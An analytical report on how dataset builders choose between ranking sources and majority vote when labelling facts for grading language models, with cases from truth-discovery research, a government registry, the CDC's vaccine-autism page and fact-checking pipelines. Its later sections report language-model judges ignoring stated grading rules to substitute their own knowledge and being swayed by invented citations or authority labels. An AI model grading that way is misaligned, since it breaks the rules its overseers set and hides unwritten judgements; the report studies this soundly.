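| Dataset | Vote | Best algorithm | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 98.0% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Flights | 82.1% | 91.1% | 9.1 |
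| Weather | 63.1% | 64.4% | 1.4 |
| City populations | 82.1% | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| Biographies | 70.7% | 70.9% | 0.2 |

The average gain is 3.2 points, which overstates what a builder should expect, because a different algorithm did best each time and the builder wouldn't know in advance which to use. Accu, the best algorithm on flights, scored 52.3% on weather, almost 11 points below the vote.

Tests on artificial data also showed where the algorithms fail. In one scenario, 80% of the sources were always wrong and 20% were always right. When each item had only a few competing values, most of the algorithms did worse than random guessing. Outside knowledge about sources is most valuable in cases like this, where agreement is most misleading. A builder who could identify even one of the accurate sources could have followed it and been right on everything it covered.

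The low scores on the weather data may partly reflect errors in AccuWeather's data, which the researchers treated as the truth. The algorithms' results looked like those from artificial data in which each source was right only 35% of the time, and Waguih and Berti-Équille took this as a reason to doubt AccuWeather as a standard.

### Language models and fixed rules

More recent work gives the conflicting values to a language model and asks it to choose. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall:

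| Dataset | Vote | Best older algorithm | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.577 | 0.696 | 0.782 |
| Film directors and years | 0.583 | 0.796 | 0.817 |
| Flights | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.912 |

The model beat the vote easily, but the comparison favors the model more than it appears to. The vote can return only one value, which puts it at a disadvantage when a book has several authors. For flights, sites wrote the same time in different formats, which the older methods had trouble matching. Some of the model's lead therefore probably comes from reading formats well rather than from judging sources. The lead doesn't seem to come from remembered timetables, since replacing the flight numbers with meaningless labels lowered the best score only to 0.905.

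The result also depends heavily on the model. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini on flights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.336, mainly because it returned few of the correct values. Kucuk and colleagues didn't test a fixed ranking. Two other papers give reasons for caution about leaving the choice to a model. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models responded slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that they favored repeated claims.

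*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses a fixed formula instead. When AI agents write conflicting claims to a shared memory, a program scores each claim on its age, type of evidence and author's track record. A database record gets 0.90 for evidence, a document 0.75 and an agent's unsupported claim 0.30. If the total scores differ by 0.05 or less, the program keeps both claims.

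On 495 questions where only the type of evidence could separate the claims, the program replaced a correct value with a wrong one in 3.9% of its decisions. A rule that always kept the latest claim did so in 12.2%. But the program decided only 21% of the cases, compared with 89% for the simpler rule. Jlassi and colleagues didn't include a majority vote, so their results support ranking by evidence over ranking by date but are little help in judging whether ranking is better than voting.

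Berti-Equille's main experiment compares a vote with following the best source, though the sources are AI agents answering from what they know. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the vote among her 13 agents was right 62.4% of the time. The best agent, which she chose using a separate set of questions with known answers, was right 82.3%. Six of the 13 agents used the same weak base model and dominated the vote.

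Discounting agents with the same base model raised the score to 71.6%, but the gain depended on the mix of agents. In random smaller groups where the largest family was weaker than the others, the discount beat the vote 98% of the time. It lost 84% of the time where the largest family was the strongest, because copies of a good source help a vote. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that can be computed without known answers, and neither distinguished the two situations.

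No one seems to have applied both rules to the same disputed references and checked which gives better labels for grading language models. The case for either rule therefore rests on the arithmetic and on these related experiments.

### What a dataset builder has to measure

The arithmetic and the experiments point to four things that decide between the rules:

| What to measure | Favors a ranking | Favors a vote |
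|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each class of source | One class is far ahead | Several are about equal |
| Evidence roots per item | One or two | Many |
| Wrong answers | Most sources make the same mistake | Mistakes are scattered |
| Evidence for the order | Checks against outside evidence | Reputation or guesswork |

Reliability is the hardest to measure, because the builder has to settle some disputed items with evidence from outside the competing sources, as Dong and colleagues did with book covers. Settling them by vote would favor sources that usually side with the majority.

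The sample can be small if the builder only wants to know which of two sources should come first. If the archive is right 90% of the time and the gazetteer 80%, and each question has two candidate answers, finding the correct answer to 20 questions on which they disagree would put the archive ahead about 94% of the time. Berti-Equille found something similar. With 20 known answers, she could pick an agent that scored about 80% on MMLU, well above any method that used no known answers.

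A weighted vote needs more data than a ranking because it depends on how reliable each source is, not just on the order of the sources. The logarithmic formula gives infinite weight to a source that is right on all five of its test questions. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a safer weight, the measured reliability minus one-half, but it undervalues very good sources. Under that rule, five agreeing sources at 60% outweigh a dissenting source at 90%, although the dissenting source is more likely to be right.

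The builder should also check whether the order holds for every kind of question. When Li and colleagues estimated reliability separately for each attribute, such as departure time or gate, one algorithm's average precision over a month rose from 86.6% to 95.6% on flights and from 93.2% to 94.1% on stocks. But on the day they studied most closely, the same change made the flight results about a point worse. Splitting the data leaves fewer items for each estimate, so a separate ranking for each kind of question is worth having only if each kind has enough settled items.

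## Who sets the order, and what happens when the top source is wrong or changes

A builder who can't measure how reliable the sources are has to rank them another way, most obviously by official standing. The census office then ranks first on population, the company registry on corporate ownership, and the national health agency on medical questions. Supporters and critics of this order can agree that official sources are usually right, but they disagree about how much damage follows when one is wrong.

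### The argument over official sources

One reason to rank official bodies first is that they often hold the original record, and people who report to them can face penalties for false statements. A stronger reason is that it limits the discretion of whoever writes the labels. Builders who may overrule an agency whenever they think it is wrong will sometimes overrule it when it is right, and outsiders can't tell whether a label reflects the agency's judgement or the builder's opinion. If builders always follow the agency, anyone can predict and check their labels.

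Critics answer that official errors come in batches. Suppose 50 labels in a test depend on one agency's position on one subject. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the builder will get one wrong label on average and almost never more than four. If the agency instead has a 2% chance of adopting a false position on the whole subject, the average is still one, but either none of the labels is wrong or all 50 are. An average reliability score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

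Critics also worry that anyone with the authority to edit an official website can change the labels that follow it, whereas changing a majority label requires persuading many sources or creating them. If developers train on the labels, an edit to the site also affects which answers a model learns to give.

### A registry that disagrees with itself

Even without any interference, the rule "follow the official record" may not give a single answer. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether programs can identify which companies belong to the same owner. The labels come from a US government registry, where suppliers report their ultimate parent company. The public can get the registry's data through either a lookup service for single companies or a bulk archive of contract awards.

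Gupta compared the channels on the 248 companies for which both gave a separate parent:

| What the two channels had in common | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| The same parent identifier | 64.9% |
| The same parent name, ignoring differences in formatting | 73.8% |
| At least one distinctive word in the parent's name | 81.5% |

For the other 18.5%, the channels listed substantively different parents. Another 264 companies had a parent in only one channel. Of the 512 companies with a parent in at least one channel, only about 31% had the same identifier in both.

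Gupta found three causes: companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, registrations lagged behind acquisitions, and some entries were wrong. Gupta doesn't decide which channel was right in each case. The paper's labels come from the bulk archive, which listed several parents for 1,005 suppliers. For each of these, Gupta chose the parent attached to the most contract money. The lookup service keeps former owners on file, so there Gupta took the most recent parent.

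These tie-breaks can produce different labels from the same facts. Suppose a supplier wins $8 million in contracts under its old owner and $3 million after it is sold in the summer. Choosing the owner by contract value gives the old owner, while choosing by recency gives the new one. Both labels are official and consistent with a correct reading of the registry.

The agreement rate doesn't show how accurate either channel is. If one channel had every name right, the other would be right 73.8% of the time. If both were equally accurate, erred independently and never made the same mistake, each would be right about 86% of the time, because 0.86 × 0.86 is about 0.74. Both could also be less accurate than that, since a supplier's false declaration would reach both channels.

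Gupta therefore checked the labels against the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The lists and the registry have separate origins. The lists confirmed 64.2% of the hardest links, where the names of the parent and subsidiary share no distinctive word. When Gupta matched subsidiaries to the wrong parents, the lists confirmed 0.16%. The unconfirmed links aren't necessarily errors, because SEC rules let companies leave out minor subsidiaries.

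Gupta warns that a method scoring much above 73.8% against these labels is probably learning the registry's noise. The sample is small, but a builder using any official database could run the same comparison before trusting it.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An official source can also change because the person in charge orders it. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient, as a saved copy of its page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) shows. On November 19, 2025, the agency reversed its position. It now said the old conclusion was "not an evidence-based claim" because research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause of autism. It also said health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

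Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, according to an article in the health magazine POZ. The head of a group that includes current and former health staff said in the same article that nobody had asked the CDC's own developmental disability group for input. Axios (2025), citing *The Washington Post*, also reported that the agency's career scientists were not consulted. Koda reported for CNN, in *What parents should know about autism and vaccines*, that the health department defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science".

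Other organizations rejected the change within days. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said the CDC had altered the site "to promote false information", in a statement published by Patient Care (2025). AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) also called the new claim false. On November 27 a World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025).

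The CDC's page also contradicts itself, because it still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. Kennedy had needed Senator Bill Cassidy's vote for his confirmation, and Cassidy said Kennedy had promised not to remove such statements, KFF Health News reported. A footnote originally attributed the heading to this agreement.

In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a sentence saying that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism, but left the rest of the text unchanged. The disputed claim is still the first key point on the page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith and backed the nominee to lead the agency, but still considered the page wrong, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026).

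No new evidence has emerged to support the page. In August 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's research had yet to produce evidence of a link, though the president had blamed vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to childhood vaccination. By then, many pediatricians had in effect changed their source precedence rule. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) found that they felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some were writing their own.

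### The same claims under three orders

Suppose a fact-checking dataset contains the claim "Vaccines do not cause autism", along with narrower claims about two vaccines. MMR protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and DTaP against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The available verdicts are supported, refuted and not enough evidence. These are the labels that three plausible rules would probably produce:

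| Rule | All vaccines, October 2025 | All vaccines, late 2026 | MMR, late 2026 | DTaP, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency first | Supported | Not enough evidence | Unclear | Not enough evidence |
| Systematic reviews first | Supported | Supported | Supported | Depends on which review comes first |
| Majority of agencies | Supported | Supported, if enough countries count | Supported | Supported, if enough countries count |

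Under a "national agency first" rule, the general claim that vaccines don't cause autism loses its "supported" label in November 2025. It doesn't become "refuted", because the CDC doesn't assert that vaccines cause autism. A labeller who relied on the heading of the CDC's page could still choose "supported". On MMR, the CDC reports that reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but disputes the studies behind them, so two careful labellers could disagree.

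In training, the change could reverse a reward. With the TruthRL rewards, a model that plainly answers "no" when asked if vaccines cause autism would get +1 under the October label but could get −1 under the new one, even though no review had overturned the earlier findings.

A "systematic reviews first" rule keeps the general label stable, because the WHO's review agrees with its earlier ones. The DTaP label is harder to settle. In 2021 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the same US department as the CDC, found too little evidence to support or reject a link between that vaccine and autism. The WHO's review is newer but covers vaccines in general. A builder has to decide whether a newer, broader review outranks an older, more specific one, a kind of conflict that the International Law Commission left to context.

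The CDC's page exploits this gap by quoting real reviews that found insufficient evidence on DTaP and using them to reject a statement about all vaccines. An official defending the change could therefore claim to be putting reviews first. A rule that matches each claim to evidence of the same scope would prevent findings on DTaP from being applied to MMR, but it wouldn't settle what to say about DTaP itself. The required strength of evidence also matters. No finite set of studies can rule out every possible effect, so a builder who applied the CDC's new standard consistently would have to mark many ordinary safety claims as "not enough evidence".

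If only the CDC and the WHO count, a "majority of agencies" rule produces a tie. The American Academy of Pediatrics could break it, but it is a professional society, so the builder would have to decide whether to include it. Adding health agencies from other countries would almost certainly restore the "supported" grade, but their positions wouldn't be independent because they rely on many of the same studies.

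Defenders of official sources could reasonably reply that this is one unusual page and the CDC is still the best source for many other facts, such as its own vaccination schedule. But a builder following a written ranking can't recognize an unusual page unless the ranking includes a test for one.

### What developers and the US government ask for

The general principles that developers publish don't settle a case like this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that truth-seeking can require disagreeing with experts, and that the model should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, called for a fair account of significant views, especially those with support from reliable sources. Neither document automatically ranks government bodies first. Someone still has to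 judge which evidence is clear or which source is reliable, so a grader can't derive a gold label from either document.

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, makes "truth-seeking" one of two principles that vendors must follow for the language models the US government buys. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

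The order doesn't rank sources, so it could support two different answers about whether vaccines cause autism. A vendor could cite the weight of the research and have its model say they don't. An official could cite the CDC's page and argue that reliable information is contradictory, so a plain "no" is overconfident. They would disagree about whether the page is reliable, and a requirement to seek the truth doesn't resolve that.

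### Choosing an encyclopedia also chooses an order

A builder who takes reference answers from an encyclopedia also relies on its editors' choice of sources. On Wikipedia, volunteers choose sources under public rules that anyone can dispute. On Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, the language model Grok writes the articles and selects the citations, and readers can only suggest corrections.

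*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on the same subjects, with nearly 600,000 citations between them. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's, 2.7 times Grokipedia's share. Grokipedia cited proportionally more government, corporate and opinion sources. Its share of NGO and think tank material was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share of user-generated content, such as forum posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

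How much Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's sources differ depends on the subject. In history and society articles, academic sources averaged 36% of citations on Wikipedia and 14% on Grokipedia, while government sources averaged 9% and 17%. The two articles on Switzerland had nearly the same mix of sources, but the two on the Holocaust had very different mixes. A builder who switched encyclopedias could therefore substantially change the mix of sources for some topics and barely change it for others.

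These figures don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. The categories describe kinds of source, not their quality, and the sample consists of heavily edited Wikipedia articles. Mehdizadeh and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Triedman and Mantzarlis that Grokipedia cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. Because that finding relies on Wikipedia's own ranking of sources, it can't show which encyclopedia's ranking is better.

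The study also tested how consistently people sort sources into classes, which any ranking depends on. Two people agreed on 90% of the citations that two AI models had classified the same way, but on 30% of those the models had classified differently. The models agreed on 81.8% of a sample balanced across the eight categories, so the two people would probably have agreed on about 79% of that sample. If the classes in a precedence rule are as hard to tell apart, about one source in five could be ranked differently depending on who sorts it.

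### Ranking by topic and dating the rule

One remedy is a separate ranking for each topic. Wikipedia, for example, has a separate guideline for medical sources. A builder could put the CDC first for what its vaccination schedule contains and systematic reviews first for what vaccines do. That would have kept the label on autism correct without discarding everything the CDC publishes. It wouldn't help with Gupta's registry, where both channels are the right source for the topic.

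A builder can also date each version of the rule and keep a copy of every source. Anyone can then see that a label followed the CDC's page as it stood in October 2025. Without a copy, even the date of a change can be uncertain. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* was updated with other sources and explains why, which is good practice. But its note dates the CDC's change to "Wednesday, November 18, 2025", and that Wednesday was the 19th.

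Saved copies preserve mistakes along with good information. In May 2026 a publisher retracted a 2010 study that had found more autism among boys vaccinated against hepatitis B. A dataset builder who froze the evidence in April would still have the study on file as valid. The CDC hadn't removed it from its website by July either, as NOTUS reported in *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. A frozen dataset therefore needs regular checks for retractions, and a new version whenever a retraction changes a label.

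Dating the rule doesn't tell a builder when to reject an agency's new position. Going back to the October text would mean overruling the CDC, which is what defenders of a fixed order want to prevent. A builder could limit this discretion by writing the test in advance, for example by accepting a changed position only if the agency identifies new evidence and its own specialists have assessed it. According to published accounts, the CDC's change would fail the second condition. No dataset seems to have adopted such a test, and outsiders often couldn't find out whether an agency had met it.

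### Appeals

The US health department (HHS) already has an appeal procedure in its *Information Quality Guidelines*, which let people ask its agencies to correct what they publish. On November 23, 2025, Ivey (2025) asked the CDC to remove the sentence about ignored studies, arguing that researchers had examined and debunked the best-known one. The goal is to respond within 60 days. After 173 days, CDC (2026) wrote that it was still reviewing the request and expected to reply by July 15, and the sentence is still on the page.

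The same day, Larson (2025), a researcher with a background in vaccines, sent the agency 24 objections. Some were specific and useful. For example, the page states that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines, and Larson traced this to a survey with 77 responses. But Larson also objected that a figure on Asperger's syndrome wasn't in the cited chart, when the page had cited a different chart for that figure. Because appeals can contain errors too, whoever handles one has to check each point instead of accepting or rejecting the whole.

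A slow appeal can become pointless before anyone decides it. The CDC took until April 16, 2026, to answer requests from October and November 2024 about other health guidance. By then it had changed the guidance, so it replied that the requests no longer applied (CDC, 2026). A disputed dataset label could similarly affect several generations of models before the dataset's builder rules on the complaint.

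An appeal over a dataset has the advantage that it can go to the builder instead of the agency whose statement is in question. The builder can stop relying on a CDC page if there is a reason under the rule to do so, even if the CDC doesn't change the page. Polymarket's process for challenging outcomes suggests that people will use such a procedure when money is at stake. The procedure would also need a deadline, and the builder could mark a label as disputed until making a decision.

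### Grading under several orders

A builder who can't defend one order over all others can grade the answers under several and publish every score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and three rules give the same label on 960 of them. Model A gets 720 of those right and Model B gets 716. On the other 40, Model A tends to follow the national agency and Model B tends to follow the reviews:

| Rule | Model A, contested questions right | Model B, contested questions right | Model A's score | Model B's score |
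|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency first | 30 | 8 | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| Systematic reviews first | 8 | 30 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Majority of agencies | 10 | 28 | 73.0% | 74.4% |

Model A wins under one rule and loses under the other two, although only 4% of the questions are contested. Publishing only the first row would make a choice about which source takes precedence look like a difference in what the models know. Scoring under all three rules takes little extra work once the builder has found the contested questions, because the grades on the other 960 don't depend on the rule.

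No published test for language models seems to have done this with competing orders of sources. In the closest examples, Gupta reported agreement under three definitions of a match, and the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam gave different rates of expert disagreement for different counting rules. Anyone could widen the range by adding an absurd order, so the builder should choose the orders before seeing any scores and explain why each is credible.

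A range of scores is less useful for training because each answer needs a single reward. A developer could leave the 40 contested questions out of the training data and keep them for evaluation, so that the model isn't trained to favor one agency's position on them.

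## Whether automated graders and fact-checking pipelines follow their stated rule

Grading answers under several source rankings works only if the grader applies each ranking. An automated grader can fail to do this because its instructions don't cover the conflict or because it doesn't follow them. Researchers have found both problems, though mostly in tests with a single reference or a set of search results, not a ranked list of sources.

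### How a fact-checking pipeline reaches a verdict

A long answer can mix dozens of true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole answer gives little information. A fact-checking pipeline splits the answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The score is usually the share of supported claims.

FActScore (2023) checks biographies claim by claim, with Wikipedia as the only authority. If a model writes that someone "was born in Seville in 1950 and became a chemist", the program checks the birthplace, year and profession separately, and the score is 2/3 if Wikipedia supports two of them. Under its written rule, Wikipedia prevails in every conflict with another source. FActScore has no rule for conflicts within Wikipedia because it explicitly assumes there won't be any. The contradictions behind the FEVEROUS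 labels show that this assumption sometimes fails. The date of the Wikipedia copy also matters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusted the pipeline partly because the supplied copy was out of date.

SAFE, from 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and checks that it is relevant to the question. The model then writes up to five search queries and gives a verdict based on the results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats a criticism that the relevance check discards many claims that could have been verified. SAFE has no order of precedence among websites. Google's ranking determines which pages the model sees, and the model chooses which of them to rely on.

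A more recent system, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), leaves even the decision to search to the model. It uses small models trained to run the whole process. The model lists the claims, groups them by subject, and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs one search for the group, summarizes the evidence in a sentence, and judges all the claims. The best version needed 3.14 searches per answer, about 80% fewer than the earlier system that used the fewest.

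In effect, a confident model's memory outranks every web page, because the model never opens one. The instructions present this as a way to save searches, but it is also a source precedence rule. About 15% of the verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong. (Some of those claims did get a search, because the model was less sure of others in the same group.)

Once the model searches, it has no written rule for resolving conflicts between pages. The instructions for creating the training examples define a claim as "supported" if the evidence substantiates it and "unsupported" if the evidence contradicts it, so both definitions apply when one page substantiates the claim and another contradicts it. The one-sentence summary that precedes the model's verdict may then leave out the disagreement.

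The training examples also contain an unstated rule for handling conflicting sources. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the correct labels and had to search and reason its way to them when it wrote the examples, so the way the original labellers handled conflicts became part of the training.

| Pipeline | Evidence | Which source wins a conflict | Is this written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, over any outside source | Yes, but not for conflicts within Wikipedia |
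| SAFE | Google Search | Whichever result the model believes | No |
| EAVer | The model's memory, then search | Memory if the model is confident, otherwise whichever result it believes | Only the decision to search |

On a separate set of claims labelled by people, the newer system, EAVer, wrongly accepted 36% of the unsupported ones, compared with 47% for FActScore and 66% for SAFE. Without search or special training, the same small model accepted 90%.

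Other projects combine these approaches. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checks biographies against Wikipedia and uses Google Search for a different test. Its verifier for the final evaluation labels claims "not known" when the evidence neither confirms nor refutes them, while the verifier that prepares its training data has to label them "not supported". *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks summaries against a pool of evidence from the original document and web pages. If a summary repeats a mistake in the document, the pool contains evidence both for and against the claim. The claim is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and the grader can't tell from the pooled evidence whether to grade faithfulness or factual accuracy.

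### When human fact-checkers supply the labels

Some datasets take their labels from professional fact-checkers, so the labels depend on which organization checked the claim. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Sian Lee, Aiping Xiong and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings to about 30% of the 749 claims both had rated. Most of the differences were minor, such as "false" versus "mostly false", and only one contradiction remained after the researchers adjusted for these.

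In 2018 Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true".

The rate of disagreement therefore depends on how a dataset builder converts the ratings into labels. Merging "false" with "mostly false" removes many disagreements and loses little information. A builder who wants only two labels also has to count "half true" as either true or false, and this is the rating fact-checkers apply least consistently.

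### Faithful to the reference, or correct?

Even with a single short reference, a grader needs to know what to do about claims that the reference doesn't mention. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this part of the instructions matters. They studied labels for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model, and wrote two competing definitions as formulas:

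y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

Here a is the model's answer, R is the set of reference answers, and c is any claim in the answer. The label is 1, for a hallucination, if the condition in brackets holds, and 0 otherwise. Under the first formula, which measures reference faithfulness, a single claim that the reference doesn't support makes the label 1. Under the second, which measures factual correctness, the label is 1 only if the answer contains a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

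Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris". Both formulas count "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" as hallucinations. Only the first counts "Paris, which lies on the Seine" as one, because the extra detail is true but missing from the reference.

Under the second formula, any claim that contradicts the reference still counts as a hallucination, even if the claim is true. If the reference for the invented town is 1842, an answer of 1840 is a hallucination under both formulas, even if the archive proves it right.

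The instructions for the human annotators set the same order. Annotators first compared each claim with the reference, and could consult Wikipedia or the wider web only if the reference didn't settle the matter. They could also use AI tools, but not as the only basis for a label. The instructions are inconsistent about true answers that contradict a wrong reference. They define an answer as free of hallucination if its specific claims are factually correct, but the step-by-step procedure marks these answers as hallucinations.

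Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three existing tests and had three small models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently and agreed on 90.3% of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Nobody recorded how often the annotators looked beyond the reference, so we can't tell how many labels depend on outside sources.

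Seven language-model judges then labelled the same answers, first with instructions based on faithfulness and then with instructions based on correctness. The table adds up their errors across the three answering models, treating the human labels as the truth:

| Judge | Faithfulness: good answers flagged (of 499) | Faithfulness: hallucinations missed (of 401) | Correctness: good answers flagged | Correctness: hallucinations missed |
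|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness cut GPT-5.4's errors from 385 to 123. The new instructions were also longer and more structured, so the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each criterion. Its agreement with the human annotator (kappa) was 0.41 with the short faithfulness version and 0.31 with the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the correctness versions. The criterion therefore made most of the difference. The short correctness version needed little more than a sentence saying that true information missing from the reference isn't a hallucination.

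GPT-5.4 may have flagged 381 good answers because it followed the faithfulness instructions, which defined any claim without support in the reference as a hallucination and banned outside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 probably let many true but unsupported additions through. If so, Claude agreed with the human labels partly because it didn't follow the stated rule, and its results in the first two columns don't necessarily make it the better judge. Confirming this would require human labels under the faithfulness criterion, which Valjakka and colleagues don't have.

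Knowing the rule didn't ensure that a judge graded correctly. All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases under the correctness instructions, yet Llama-3-8B then missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations. The judges had no search tool in these tests, so they had to rely on memory where the human annotators could look things up.

### Judges that overrule the reference

If the rule makes the reference final, a judge should grade by the reference even when it looks wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language-model judges do this by replacing correct references with false ones. They used the grading instructions from SimpleQA and questions from four existing tests.

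Each question had an original reference, a swapped one, and an answer that matched each. A judge that followed the reference would accept the matching answer and reject the other, whichever reference it was given. Some swaps were random, such as replacing the tiger Shere Khan with the American actor Bing Russell as the main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes, such as saying Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

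The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The table shows how often four of the judges gave the verdict that the reference called for:

| Judge | Before random swap | After random swap | Before plausible swap | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
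| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. On SciQ, it accepted only 14% of answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. The failures almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with a judge's prior belief, so the judges could follow the instructions but often relied on their own knowledge instead.

Directly ordering GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its loss on random science swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, which is still too high. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, and GPT-4o repeatedly cited facts from memory as grounds for ignoring the reference in a sample of its written reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped with most of the plausible swaps, so its effect depends on how absurd the reference seems.

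Newer judges may largely avoid this problem. GPT-5, from 2025, lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four tests. Plausible swaps are also more like the errors in real datasets than random swaps are, and most judges handled plausible swaps much better. Still, developers often use small, cheap models as graders because training requires so many verdicts, and GPT-5's result doesn't show that those models follow the reference.

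A source precedence rule makes a difference only when it departs from the answer that most sources give. A judge trained on the web has probably seen the majority answer more often, so if it overrules the reference, it may restore the label that the rule was meant to replace. Lee and colleagues found that judges overruled the reference more often for famous people than for obscure ones, and less often for facts that change quickly. A judge would therefore probably accept the archive's date for a small town, since it has little other information about the town, but would be more likely to overrule a "not enough evidence" label on vaccines and autism that came from following the CDC.

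When a reference is wrong, many people would want the judge to overrule it. Doing so makes the score more accurate, but it also makes the score depend on an unwritten rule that nobody can inspect. A builder who wants judges to correct references can have the judge flag suspicious ones for review while still grading by the stated rule.

Grading instructions sometimes leave open whether the judge should follow the reference or the facts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has a judge decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can be both, so a strict judge would have to fail every answer. Other judges might prioritize one criterion over the other.

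Feng and colleagues recommend trusting a match and looking up independent facts when the reference doesn't settle the answer, because mismatches are less informative than matches. This saves work, but outside facts then determine the grade for some answers, so a builder with a strict precedence rule would have to limit the lookup to sources the rule allows.

### Invented experts and citations

Judges can also give weight to signs of authority that the rule doesn't mention. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added made-up references to answers to see whether judges would prefer those answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes the result as a vulnerability to cues of authority. A grader can catch made-up references only by checking whether the cited works exist.

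A label can have a similar effect without any citation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models compare pairs of texts and changed only the texts' origin labels. The judges preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as model-written, and both to those labelled as unknown in origin. GPT-4o most favored texts labelled "expert". In a test on creative writing, swapping the labels "new" (2025) and "old" (1950) shifted 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts toward the text labelled as new, compared with 4% for a Gemini model. The labels were on answers rather than sources, but a judge with the same bias might favor a gazetteer's new edition over an old archive record even when the grading rule ignores dates.

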